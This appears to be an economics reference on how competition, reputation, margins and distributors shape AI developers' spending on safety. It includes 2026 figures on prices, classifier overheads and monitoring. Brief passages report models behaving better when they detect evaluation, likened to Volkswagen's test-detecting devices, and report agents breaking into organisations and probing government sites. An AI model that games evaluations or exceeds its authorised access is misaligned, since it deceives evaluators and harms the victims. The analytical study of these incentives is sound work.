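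OpenAI's rivals showed little sign of waiting for it in September. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on the 22nd, and Google announced its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on the 30th. Both companies must have trained these models well before OpenAI's broader pause, so their later releases will be better evidence of whether the pause influenced them.

Some developers have called for slowing down together. In September Dario Amodei proposed "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to back developing tools for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the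 leading companies' profits. Both sides could be right, since a common rule can reduce danger and also keep out challengers. The companies' support is weak evidence either way, because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that even a firm that cares only about profit may want rules that relieve it of the pressure to keep up.

Amodei also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. If these evaluators could tell each company how far its rivals' unreleased models had advanced, they would remove some of the secrecy that makes a slower pace hard to sustain.

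On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and does not limit the pace of development. Gan therefore expects it not to slow the race, although the audits could still make development safer. In Gan's scenario, even a shared rule that delayed development by at most 12 months would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. Before agreeing on such a rule among themselves, the companies would have to find out whether competition law allows it.

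## What changes when buyers cannot check how safe a model is?

The theories of quality competition described earlier assume that buyers can judge a product's quality before they pay. But a company buying an AI model has to trust the developer about much of the model's safety. Sellers can therefore pass off unsafe models as safe, and a developer that has promised safety can provide less than it promised and keep the savings.

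### Why safe sellers might leave the market

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses second-hand cars to describe the problem of hidden quality. Owners know whether their cars are good but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them, and the cars left on the market are mostly bad.

Suppose ten developers sell models to bookkeeping companies. Five have protected their models against malicious instructions hidden in invoices. A protected model is worth $10 a month to a customer and costs $8 to supply, while an unprotected one is worth $4 and costs $3. Customers can't tell the two kinds apart, so they will pay only the average value, $7. The five safe developers would lose $1 on every customer, so they stop selling. Customers realise this and offer $4. Every customer ends up with an unprotected model,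 although each would have paid more than $8 for a model it could tell was protected.

If eight of the ten developers had protected their models, the average value would be $8.80 and the safe developers could stay. But unlike a car's owner, who cannot choose the car's quality, a developer chooses how much to spend on safety. Each of the eight could save $5 per customer by dropping the protection, and customers would pay the same price because they could not tell. Something other than price would therefore have to keep these developers from dropping it.

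Akerlof suggested guarantees and brand names as remedies when buyers cannot judge quality. Guarantees do little here because developers' standard terms say that outputs are supplied "as is" and cap damages. That leaves brand names, which help only if customers eventually learn when a developer has let them down.

### What customers can't learn from experience

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Michael Darby and Edi Karni, 1973) introduced the idea of credence qualities, which are expensive, rather than impossible, to judge after purchase. For example, if a garage replaces a part and the car runs well, the driver still doesn't know whether the old part needed replacing.

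A bookkeeping company that pays extra for a developer to screen its invoices can't tell, after a year without a detected theft, whether the screening stopped attacks, nobody attacked, or a thief got in unnoticed. The year would probably have looked the same to the company if the developer had screened only one invoice in ten.

By this definition, customers can check a credence quality if they spend enough. Suppose a thorough test of the screening costs $100,000. A bank that could lose $5 million might pay for it, but a company that spends $50,000 a year on its model would not. Darby and Karni argued that some fraud will survive in a free market because, beyond a certain point, detecting it costs more than tolerating it.

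When a bank tests a model's safety, small customers benefit if they buy the same model and hear about the result. They lose that benefit if the developer sells the bank a better-protected version.

*Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) found that even when buyers judge quality imperfectly after using a product, better firms end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied. For example, if two developers each attract 100 new customers a quarter, and one loses 5% of its customers each quarter while the other loses 10%, their customer numbers will settle at 2,000 and 1,000. But this rewards a developer only for avoiding failures that make its customers unhappy, so it doesn't reward protecting people who aren't its customers.

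### What keeps a promise worth keeping

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out how much a seller must earn for its reputation to keep it honest. Their model has no courts, and managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. Customers can punish a cheat only by taking their business elsewhere, which hurts the seller only if it was making money on that business. In a perfectly competitive market, the price just covers the cost of supplying what was promised, so the seller loses nothing when customers leave and always cheats. Customers foresee this and pay only for the most basic product.

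A higher price gives the seller something to lose. Suppose a developer promises a safeguard that costs it *c* per task, and earns a margin of *m* per task after paying for it. A dollar earned next quarter is worth *d* dollars today, partly because the developer may lose the customer for some other reason first. If the developer skips the safeguard, there is a chance *q* each quarter that customers find out, in which case they all leave for good. For a developer that sells one task a quarter:

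- Skipping the safeguard this quarter saves it *c*.
- Its profits from next quarter onwards are worth *dm*/(1 − *d*) today, and it loses them with probability *q*.
- It therefore keeps its promise only if *c* is no more than *qdm*/(1 − *d*), which means that *m* must be at least *c*(1 − *d*)/(*dq*).

The answer is the same if the developer plans to keep cheating until customers find out.

Suppose the safeguard costs 5 cents per task, the developer's other costs are 40 cents, and *d* is 0.9.

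| Chance per quarter that customers find out | Average time until they do | Margin needed | Lowest price at which the promise is credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | One quarter | 0.6 cents | 45.6 cents |
| 5% | 5 years | 11 cents | 56 cents |
| 1% | 25 years | 56 cents | $1.01 |

If the chance is 1%, customers would have to pay more than twice the cost of the task to be sure of getting a safeguard that costs 5 cents, so many would rather do without the safeguard.

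*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980) derives the same condition and gives safety features as an example of something difficult to detect even after purchase. The model also implies that a developer has much more reason to fear a failure that customers will discover slowly but surely than one they may never discover. If customers were certain to find out after a year, the margin needed would be 2.6 cents, less than a quarter of what the developer needs when customers have a 5% chance of finding out every three months.

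The margin isn't all profit, because a new seller has to earn its reputation first. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) describes the higher price as partly a repayment of the cost of building that reputation. Until buyers believe that a newcomer's model has the safeguard, the newcomer has to sell it at the price of an unprotected model and loses 5 cents on every task. If customers have a 5% chance each quarter of noticing the difference, these losses last five years on average. Established developers therefore face less competition from safer newcomers when safety is hard to check.

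Reputation is an imperfect incentive for quality even when customers eventually find out how good a product is, because the reward comes late. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, showed that sellers who set their quality only once will choose lower quality than they would if buyers could see it from the start.

A developer's margin here is its price minus the costs it could still avoid. Money already spent on training a model doesn't reduce that margin, but ongoing research spending does. Frontier developers charge well above the cost of serving customers, though research takes up much of the difference. A smaller margin is enough to deter a developer from cheating on safety if its staff would refuse to take part or would tell a journalist, because customers could learn of the cheating from a leak.

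### How competition can remove the margin

A developer that needs an 11-cent margin to stay honest may lose that margin if rivals undercut its price. Earlier economists assumed that customers would distrust anyone who charged less than the price needed to keep a seller honest. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, objected that this distrust is irrational. A developer keeps its promise this quarter because of the money it expects to make later, so a temporary discount doesn't make it more likely to cheat.

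Suppose two developers each sell 10 million tasks a quarter at an 11-cent margin. One cuts its price by 5 cents for a single quarter and permanently gains another million tasks a quarter. The discount costs it about $440,000 that quarter, but the new business has a present value of about $1 million. Customers can trust the discounted product because the developer now has more future business to protect. Its rival has the same reason to offer discounts, so neither can rely on the 11-cent margin. Without that margin, neither has enough reason to supply the safeguard.

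Kranton showed that honest production breaks down when a price cut wins enough lasting business to pay for itself and doesn't make the firm's sales more erratic. Erratic sales matter because a firm that has an unusually good quarter and expects a worse one is more tempted to cheat. The margin can survive where customers rarely switch, or come back as soon as the discount ends.

A firm also needs enough computing power to serve the customers it wins, so the current shortage may be helping to protect the profit margins that support safety. Those margins could shrink when the data centres now under construction open.

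Firms could also protect the margin by agreeing not to undercut one another. Kranton describes medieval guilds that forbade butchers to add flour to lard and limited competition among members, for example by banning work after nightfall. However, such an agreement would also benefit firms that only wanted higher prices.

Evidence from the airline industry gives the theory some support. According to Kranton, a 1990 study by Nancy Rose found that more profitable American carriers were safer, especially among small airlines. The comparison with AI is reasonable because passengers can't inspect an airline's maintenance. However, a correlation between profit and safety doesn't show which one causes the other.

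### Why customers need somewhere else to go

The calculation above assumes that every customer leaves a developer that breaks its promise. If only a quarter of them leave, the developer needs four times the margin, or 44 cents instead of 11. Customers with no good alternative may stay even if they are very angry, so a developer without rivals can also be hard to discipline.

*Imperfect competition and commitment* (Bar-Isaac, 2004) models both effects. In it, one firm can cut its quality while its rivals always supply good products, and after each period customers learn what the firm did. In one example, bad quality is only slightly worse than good. The table uses that example's formulas to compare what the firm gains by cheating once with what it loses in all later periods. Both are given as shares of the profit from one honest period.

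| Number of rivals | Gain from cheating once | Value today of later losses | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | 3.7% | Cheats |
| 5 | 9.4% | 9.7% | Keeps its promise |
| 100 | 134% | 89% | Cheats |

In this example, the firm keeps its promise when it has from 3 to about two dozen rivals. A monopolist has little reason to do so, because it sells nearly as much with a bad reputation as with a good one. With five rivals, a bad reputation costs the firm enough to make keeping the promise worthwhile. With a hundred, a good reputation earns too little to be worth protecting.

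The number of frontier developers looks promising, because there are enough for customers to switch and few enough for a good reputation to be valuable. But the range that meets both conditions depends on the values in the example, and with other values it could be narrower or disappear. Bar-Isaac also assumes that customers always learn about bad quality afterwards. If they have only a 1% chance of finding out, having five alternatives doesn't help them much.

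Some developers have more to lose than their AI business. Rasmusen (2012), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, shows that a firm with a monopoly on one product can use that product's reputation to guarantee the quality of another. If a scandal over Gemini drove people away from Google's search engine, Google would lose far more than its margin on Gemini, so customers could trust its promises about Gemini even at a lower price. Anthropic has no comparable second business. But probably few people would change search engines because Gemini had leaked an accountant's files.

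### How likely are customers to find out?

Nobody has measured *q* for AI safety, and it must differ greatly between kinds of safety. Customers have to rely on tests to detect rare failures, and these tests have several weaknesses.

A model may recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Shown one from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human judges. The more capable models released since then are unlikely to be worse at this.

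*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that models were less likely to break rules covertly when they believed someone was evaluating them. A customer that tests such a model will think it safer than it is.

Volkswagen misled car buyers in a similar way. As Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* explains, the company fitted its cars with devices that detected when the cars were being tested and changed how they ran. Volkswagen did this on purpose, but a language model can learn in training to behave differently during tests without its developer intending it, and the developer may be misled as badly as its customers.

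Small trials also miss rare failures, as in the earlier example of malicious documents. To be 95% confident that a model obeys fewer than 1 in 100,000 of them, a customer would have to test it on about 300,000 without a failure. The customer would have to start again whenever the developer changed the model.

Published safety scores may not measure safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with a model's general capability. A developer can therefore report better safety results with each new model without doing extra work on safety. A customer comparing those results would mostly learn which model was more capable.

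Incidents reveal some of what tests miss, but not always quickly. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, so the public learned of the earliest break-in about three or four months after it happened. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's report says the company identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July. In late September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

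If every failure became public within six months, these delays wouldn't matter much, since the margin needed in the earlier example would rise only from 0.6 cents to 1.2 cents. Incidents that never become public matter far more, and nobody can count them. An organisation that suffers a break-in has a good chance of noticing, and may disclose it even if the developer objects. But when a model gives a dangerous answer to someone who welcomes it, nobody involved has a reason to report it.

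Even when an incident becomes public, customers may not leave. GPT-6 Astra went on sale about seven weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, yet it attracted more teams on Vercel's marketplace than Anthropic's new model did. Customers may not have cared about harm to another company, or they may have seen no point in switching because Anthropic had just disclosed break-ins of its own. If every developer has the same kind of failure, customers have no safer alternative, and the presence of several rivals no longer gives developers more reason to protect their reputations.

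### Supermarkets and vehicle tests

Two studies of other industries show that competition's effect on quality depends on what customers can see and what they want. In *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry*, Matsa (2011) used detailed records behind the US Consumer Price Index to measure quality by how often American supermarkets ran out of goods. Stores that faced more competition ran out less often, and competition from Walmart reduced shortages at large chains by about a third.

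Stores face pressure to keep their shelves stocked because shoppers notice empty shelves, dislike them, and can shop elsewhere. A developer faces similar pressure to fix a model that crashes or gets sums wrong.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that competition made vehicle testers in New York State more lenient. The study covered 28,001,355 emissions tests at 11,423 private facilities, most of which also repaired cars. The state licensed the facilities to fail vehicles that polluted too much. But drivers want to pass, and a facility that passes them may win repair work worth thousands of dollars over the years. Earlier studies of California, Mexico and New York had estimated that testers fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed.

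Bennett and colleagues found that facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Each additional competitor increased leniency, though by less each time, up to about the sixth. Facilities in crowded areas might have tested cleaner cars, so the researchers looked for other signs of cheating. New York measured the exhaust of cars built before 1996, a test mechanics could easily manipulate, and read newer cars' results from an onboard computer. Competition increased leniency more for the older cars. Facilities with more competitors were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, and facilities whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competition.

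New facilities were more lenient than established ones because they had few customers and needed to attract more. Similarly, xAI and Nous Research promoted their models as permissive. However, New York restricted what facilities could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways they could compete. AI developers can cut their prices instead, so they may have less need to weaken their safeguards.

The drivers knew they were getting lenient tests, so better information would have made the problem worse by helping them find the most lenient tester. The same is true of AI safeguards that customers dislike. A public ranking of how often each model refuses requests would help a vaccine laboratory avoid needless refusals, but it would also help a terrorist find the model least likely to refuse.

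### Which kinds of safety can reputation support?

A developer's reputation can give it a reason to keep a safeguard if customers want the safeguard, find out when it is missing, and can take profitable business elsewhere. The table applies the first two conditions to the examples from the start of this reference, to ordinary accuracy, and to the promise to delete prompts.

| Safety measure | Do customers want it? | Would they find out if the developer cut it? | Can reputation support it? |
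|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer everyday errors | Yes | Within weeks | Yes |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | Yes | Large customers might; small ones would depend on them | Partly, if the margin is large enough |
| Honest reports of work that operators check | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Honesty when nobody is watching | Yes | Rarely, and the developer may not know either | Hardly |
| Deleting prompts as promised | Yes | Only through a leak, a lawsuit or a member of staff | Partly |
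| Refusal to help with weapons | Not for their own use | Perhaps only after a disaster | Hardly |
| Storing prompts to detect misuse | Many would rather avoid it | Yes, from the contract | No; competition may discourage it |

The required margin grows quickly for a safeguard such as the refusal to help with weapons. Suppose that cutting this safeguard would lead to a disaster once in 20 years on average, and that investigators would always trace it to the model. The chance of discovery is then about 1.25% a quarter, so a safeguard that costs 5 cents per task needs a margin of 44 cents. If investigators traced only half of such disasters, the margin would have to be 89 cents. Even these margins would be enough only if every customer left a developer whose model had helped to kill strangers, and then paid more for a model whose maker promised to do better.

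## How do prices and margins affect what a developer spends on safety?

A developer with healthy margins has profits to lose if customers catch it breaking a promise. High margins also make the cost of running a filter small relative to what the developer earns on each sale, but they increase the profit it gives up when it turns a customer away or postpones a launch.

### Four costs of safety

Safety research and testing cost the same however much the developer sells. Suppose a safety research programme costs $300 million over six months. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's revenue was $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The programme would have taken 26% of revenue in the first period and less than 2% a year later. The programme would probably have grown too, because more capable models need more testing.

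Screening requests for attacks adds a computing cost to every request. If sales double, the total cost of screening doubles too, and the developer can reduce the cost per request only by finding a cheaper way to screen.

Developers lose sales when they refuse requests or restrict use. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, The Indian Express reports. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic keeps earning from these customers while it investigates them. Some of them broke commercial terms rather than safety rules, so stricter safety enforcement would cost only part of that sum. But Anthropic spends only about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers, so most of any revenue it gave up would come out of profit, unless other customers were waiting for the same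 computing power.

Delaying a new model postpones the revenue from it. Anthropic put off the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. The company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise that by 10%, with a 50% margin on the increase, a five-week delay would cost about $320 million.

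| Cost | Cost per sale as sales grow | Effect of a higher margin |
|---|---|---|
| Research and testing | Falls | Easier to afford |
| Computing on every request | Stays the same unless the safeguard becomes more efficient | Takes a smaller share of the margin |
| Sales lost to refusals or restrictions | Stays about the same | Each lost sale costs more |
| Revenue lost to delay | Stays about the same | Each week costs more |

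A high margin can make a developer less careful about whom it serves. Suppose a developer that cares only about profit sells 50 billion tokens a year to a group of customers, and expects their misuse to cost it $100,000 in legal claims. At a margin of $6 per million tokens, the developer earns $300,000 from the group before those claims, so it keeps serving them. At a margin of $1, it earns only $50,000, so it drops them.

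### How Anthropic made its filters cheaper

Anthropic's published work shows how much research can reduce the cost of screening. Its Constitutional Classifiers are models that monitor conversations with Claude and block attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7% to the computing cost of answering requests and made Claude refuse about one more ordinary conversation in every 260.

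In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to make the filter stronger and cheaper to run. They first replaced separate checks on the question and the answer with one classifier that reads both together. Testers then found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the filter cost 50% more to run. To reduce that cost, the researchers put a small classifier in front of the large one, which then had to read only about a tenth of the traffic. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that Claude already produces while writing its answer, so it costs almost nothing to run.

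| Design | Computing cost (separate checks = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version of the classifiers adds about 1% to the computing used for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. At that level of spending, a 23.7% overhead on all traffic would have cost $564 million, and a 1% overhead would have cost $24 million.

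Anthropic also says that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The new design probably accounts for only a small part of that fall, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of them.

The overhead may exceed the 1% figure on cheaper models, because the large classifier costs about the same to run whichever model it protects. On a model that costs a tenth as much to run as Opus 4.0, the overhead could approach 10%.

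Other kinds of monitoring take more computing power. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began to monitor its strongest models whenever they used tools in training or tests, and Astra whenever it used tools in any setting. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the work it covers. Like Anthropic's filter, the system starts with lightweight checks on the model's internal activity. It passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the full sequence of an agent's actions for signs of theft, sabotage or attempts to defeat safeguards. This is a much bigger job than spotting questions about weapons, so the 20% figure doesn't show that OpenAI is less efficient than Anthropic.

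### The same filter at two prices

Suppose a million tokens sell for $10 and cost $4 to serve, which leaves a margin of $6. A safety filter that adds 20 cents to the serving cost takes about 3% of that margin. If competition cuts the price to $5, the margin falls to $1 and the same filter takes 20% of it. The table adds the overheads that Anthropic and OpenAI have published.

| Filter's cost as a share of serving cost | Cost per million tokens | Share of margin at a price of $10 | Share of margin at a price of $5 |
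|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.04 | 0.7% | 4% |
| 5% | $0.20 | 3% | 20% |
| 20% | $0.80 | 13% | 80% |
| 23.7% | $0.95 | 16% | 95% |

A developer could afford any of these filters at the higher price. At the lower price, Anthropic's 2025 filter would take almost the whole margin, while its latest one would take 4% of it. Anthropic's cost reduction made the filter much easier to keep during a price war.

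These figures hold only if the developer can buy more computing power when it needs it. If it can't, a filter that adds 5% to the computing needed for each request means the developer can serve almost 5% fewer requests. At a price of $10, it then loses about 48 cents of revenue for every million tokens it used to sell, more than twice the filter's direct cost. A shortage of computing power can therefore both keep margins high and make safeguards more expensive.

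### Who pays for the filter?

If every developer had to run the 20-cent filter, each one's serving cost would rise from $4 to $4.20, and competition would push the price down to about $5.20 instead of $5. Customers would pay for the filter, and developers would lose only the sales to customers who decided to use less AI.

A developer that adds the filter alone can also charge $5.20, but its rivals still charge $5. If this loses it a fifth of its sales, it sells 80 million tokens instead of 100 million and earns $80 instead of $100. It would also earn $80 by keeping its price at $5 and paying for the filter itself. If raising the price would lose it more than a fifth of its sales, it does better to absorb the cost. Either way, if its customers place no value on the filter, it gives up at least a fifth of its profit on those sales.

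A rule that applied only to American developers would spread the cost less evenly. A company that hosted a Chinese open-weight model without the filter could still charge $5, which would limit how far the others could raise their prices.

Developers can't pass on the cost of research and testing in the same way, even when all of them bear it. This cost doesn't change what a developer earns from one more sale, so it gives the developer no immediate reason to charge more. If margins are too thin to cover the research, some developers will have to cut it, find other funding or leave the market. If some leave, prices may rise because there are fewer sellers.

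OpenAI says it won't bill customers for its new monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*), as the example predicts for a company acting alone. But much of the monitoring covers OpenAI's own training and tests, which have no customer to bill, and the company needed to repair its reputation after the Hugging Face break-in.

### Prices and profits in 2026

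Prices fell sharply in 2026. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, sells Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. The price of processing text fell by 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents, according to data from the investment research company Morningstar.

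Lower prices don't necessarily reduce total revenue. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argues that even a 90% price cut wouldn't shrink total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace. In that case developers could still afford the same research, but screening would take a larger share of revenue unless it also became cheaper. If the price fell from $10 to $1 per million tokens and customers used ten times as many tokens, revenue would stay the same, but screening that cost 20 cents per million tokens would take 20% of revenue instead of 2%.

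So far, Anthropic's costs have fallen faster than its prices. The Indian Express reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, compared with 201% a year earlier. Its operating loss for the half-year was $693 million. Since it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, it must have lost about $1.67 billion in the first quarter.

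Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter, according to Bloomberg figures that thezvi quotes. Including the expenses that this measure leaves out, the company had an operating loss of $567 million, which Rijo links to $5 billion of short-term computing. Anthropic earns a large margin on each request but has yet to make a steady profit.

OpenAI's margins appear to be thinner than Anthropic's. Epoch AI estimates that between August and December 2025 OpenAI took in $6 billion in revenue and spent $4 billion on the computing power to serve users. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* puts its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, at 39% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 33% a year earlier. Free users may explain part of the difference. Bergen (2025) cites a report that OpenAI had better computing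 margins than Anthropic on paid accounts, although Anthropic spent more efficiently on servers overall. Screening a free user's requests costs as much as screening a paying customer's, but the free user pays no subscription to cover it.

Barclays has estimated industry margins using two hypothetical developers. One earns 70% of its revenue from its API and has an adjusted gross margin of 55%, while the other earns 80% from subscriptions and has a margin of 38%. Huxiu's *模型公司每赚100美元，云厂商拿走近40美元* (2026) reports that Barclays puts the margin on paid requests at 50% to 65% or more, up from the low double digits in 2025. It estimates margins of more than 80% for direct API sales and about 70% for subscriptions. These figures come from the bank's model rather than any company's accounts, though OpenAI's 39% is close to the estimate for the subscription-based developer. Barclays expects margins to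 fall as competition grows and more computing power becomes available.

### Do high margins pay for safety?

A developer with no money can't pay for safety research, and one with very thin margins will struggle to pay for screening every request. But a developer that has the money may prefer to spend it on something else. If spending an extra $100 million on capability would bring in $300 million, and spending it on safety would bring in $50 million, a company that cares only about profit will choose capability whether it has $1 billion in the bank or $100 billion.

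OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025 to improve ChatGPT, after Google released a stronger model. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that, according to ten current and former employees, the company moved resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disputed this and said that long-term research still received most of the company's computing power and investment. The dispute was about long-term research in general, so it doesn't show that OpenAI cut safety spending. But if the employees are right, even a company that investors valued at $500 billion moved resources away from work that wouldn't help it compete soon.

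Developers don't need profits to pay for safety as long as investors supply the cash. In 2025, OpenAI spent $34 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts discussed in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. It made an operating loss of $9.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but The Decoder reports that it held more than $73 billion in cash and securities. It could therefore afford to pause some training and introduce new monitoring in August, at what it called "great cost". Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face break-in alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a tiny part of OpenAI's reserves.

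By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi. Yet it told investors that it must divide limited funds between computing power, staff and safety. Its funds can be limited despite these holdings because it has promised far more than $131.7 billion to its computing suppliers.

A developer that relies on investors' money can spend it on safety for years without making a profit, but investors expect a return, and it may find it harder to raise more if safeguards slow its growth. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

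Large companies can also pay for AI with profits from other businesses. Google and Meta can draw on advertising, while Anthropic gets nearly all its revenue from AI. Yet the Future of Life Institute graded both of them below Anthropic, so outside profits don't guarantee better safety practices. If a company uses advertising profits to sell its models below cost, rivals without such profits may have to match its prices and cut their own spending, which can leave them less money for safety.

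A high margin does little to offset the sales a developer could lose if safety measures slow its progress. Anthropic warns in its own filing that safeguards could make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, Yeni Şafak reports. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from its recent models, so falling behind could quickly reduce its sales, and the more it earns on each sale, the more it would lose. A developer in this position may readily pay for a filter or a research team but resist any measure that would delay its next model.

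### What developers disclose about safety spending

In its IPO filing, Anthropic describes safety work as "resource-intensive" and says the returns are unclear, but doesn't disclose how much it spends on safety research, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Anthropic also says in the filing that it believes the market will reward reliable and trustworthy AI. Without the spending figure, investors can't compare the cost of safety with whatever reward it brings.

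Anthropic says about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic calls this figure conservative because work that helped safety and capability equally was counted as capability work. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. If 6% of that went to safety, safety would have received about $360 million, or 2 cents of each dollar of revenue. This estimate is rough because one week may not be typical and the 6% share may not apply to all of that computing. It also leaves out salaries, the cost of screening customers' requests, and sales lost to restrictions or delay.

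Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing power as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development. Several quarters of this data could show whether safety's share of computing power rises or falls as margins change. OpenAI's estimate of its monitoring overhead covers a single safeguard, and none of the leading developers appears to publish its total spending on safety.

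Outsiders have tried to estimate developers' safety spending by counting publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found that safety's share of Anthropic's published research had fallen steadily. Anthropic may have been putting less of its effort into safety, or its product teams may simply have started to publish more.

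## Does a powerful distributor weaken or strengthen the reason to invest in safety?

If customers will pay more for a safer model, the distributor that sells it may claim part of the extra money. A cloud marketplace could demand a larger fee after the developer has paid for the research and put the safer model on sale. A developer that expects this may not do the research at all, a problem economists call hold-up.

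Suppose a developer and a distributor together earn a surplus of 100 from a model, and a safeguard that costs the developer 10 would raise that surplus to 130. The two would gain from the safeguard together, but if the developer keeps only a quarter of any gain, it receives 7.5 for spending 10, so it doesn't invest.

The distributor can lose from this too. It keeps three quarters of the 100, or 75. If it had taken 60%, the developer would have received 12 from the safeguard and invested, and the distributor would have earned 78.

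### How much a distributor can take

Battigalli, Fumagalli and Polo (2007), in *Buyer power and quality improvements*, work out what determines these shares. In their model, a single producer spends money on improving its product. Two retailers then each make the producer a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and it accepts both, one or neither. The companies can't write the quality into a contract beforehand, and the same is true of the quality of much safety research.

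Each retailer keeps its marginal contribution, which is the profit that everyone together would lose without it. Suppose a developer sells through two clouds, and the three could earn 100 together. If either cloud dropped the model, some of its customers would buy through the other, and the total would fall to 80. Each cloud therefore keeps 20, which leaves 60 for the developer. If no customers would move, the total would fall to 50, so each cloud would keep 50 and the developer would get nothing. If every customer would move, the developer would keep all 100, even though the clouds make the offers.

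Customers find it hard to leave a cloud, so by this reasoning each cloud can take a lot from developers. Battigalli and colleagues add that a retailer's own brand strengthens its position, because rivals can't sell it and customers therefore see the retailers as less alike. Amazon's Nova models may strengthen Bedrock's position in the same way.

A shortage of computing power works in the developer's favour. A developer that can't serve everyone loses little by dropping one cloud, because it can sell the same capacity through another. In the model's formula, the producer's share is (1 + σ + 2*k*σ)/(1 + σ + 2*k*σ + 4*k*), where σ measures how readily customers switch between retailers and *k* measures how cheaply the producer can expand. If no customers switch, the producer gets 20% when *k* is 1, and 50% when expansion is more expensive and *k* is 0.25. The formula leaves out the possibility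 that the dropped cloud also supplies the developer's chips.

Long relationships can solve the problem if the companies care enough about future profits. They can then sustain a split of profits that rewards the producer for quality, because a retailer that takes too much today loses the producer's cooperation later. Amazon and Google have another reason to limit the fees they charge Anthropic, because they own shares in it and higher fees reduce the value of those shares.

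### Why a strong distributor might encourage investment

Inderst and Wey (2010), in *Countervailing Power and Dynamic Efficiency*, object that a supplier's total profit is a poor guide to its incentive to invest, because a large buyer can take more of the total and still leave the supplier a larger share of any increase.

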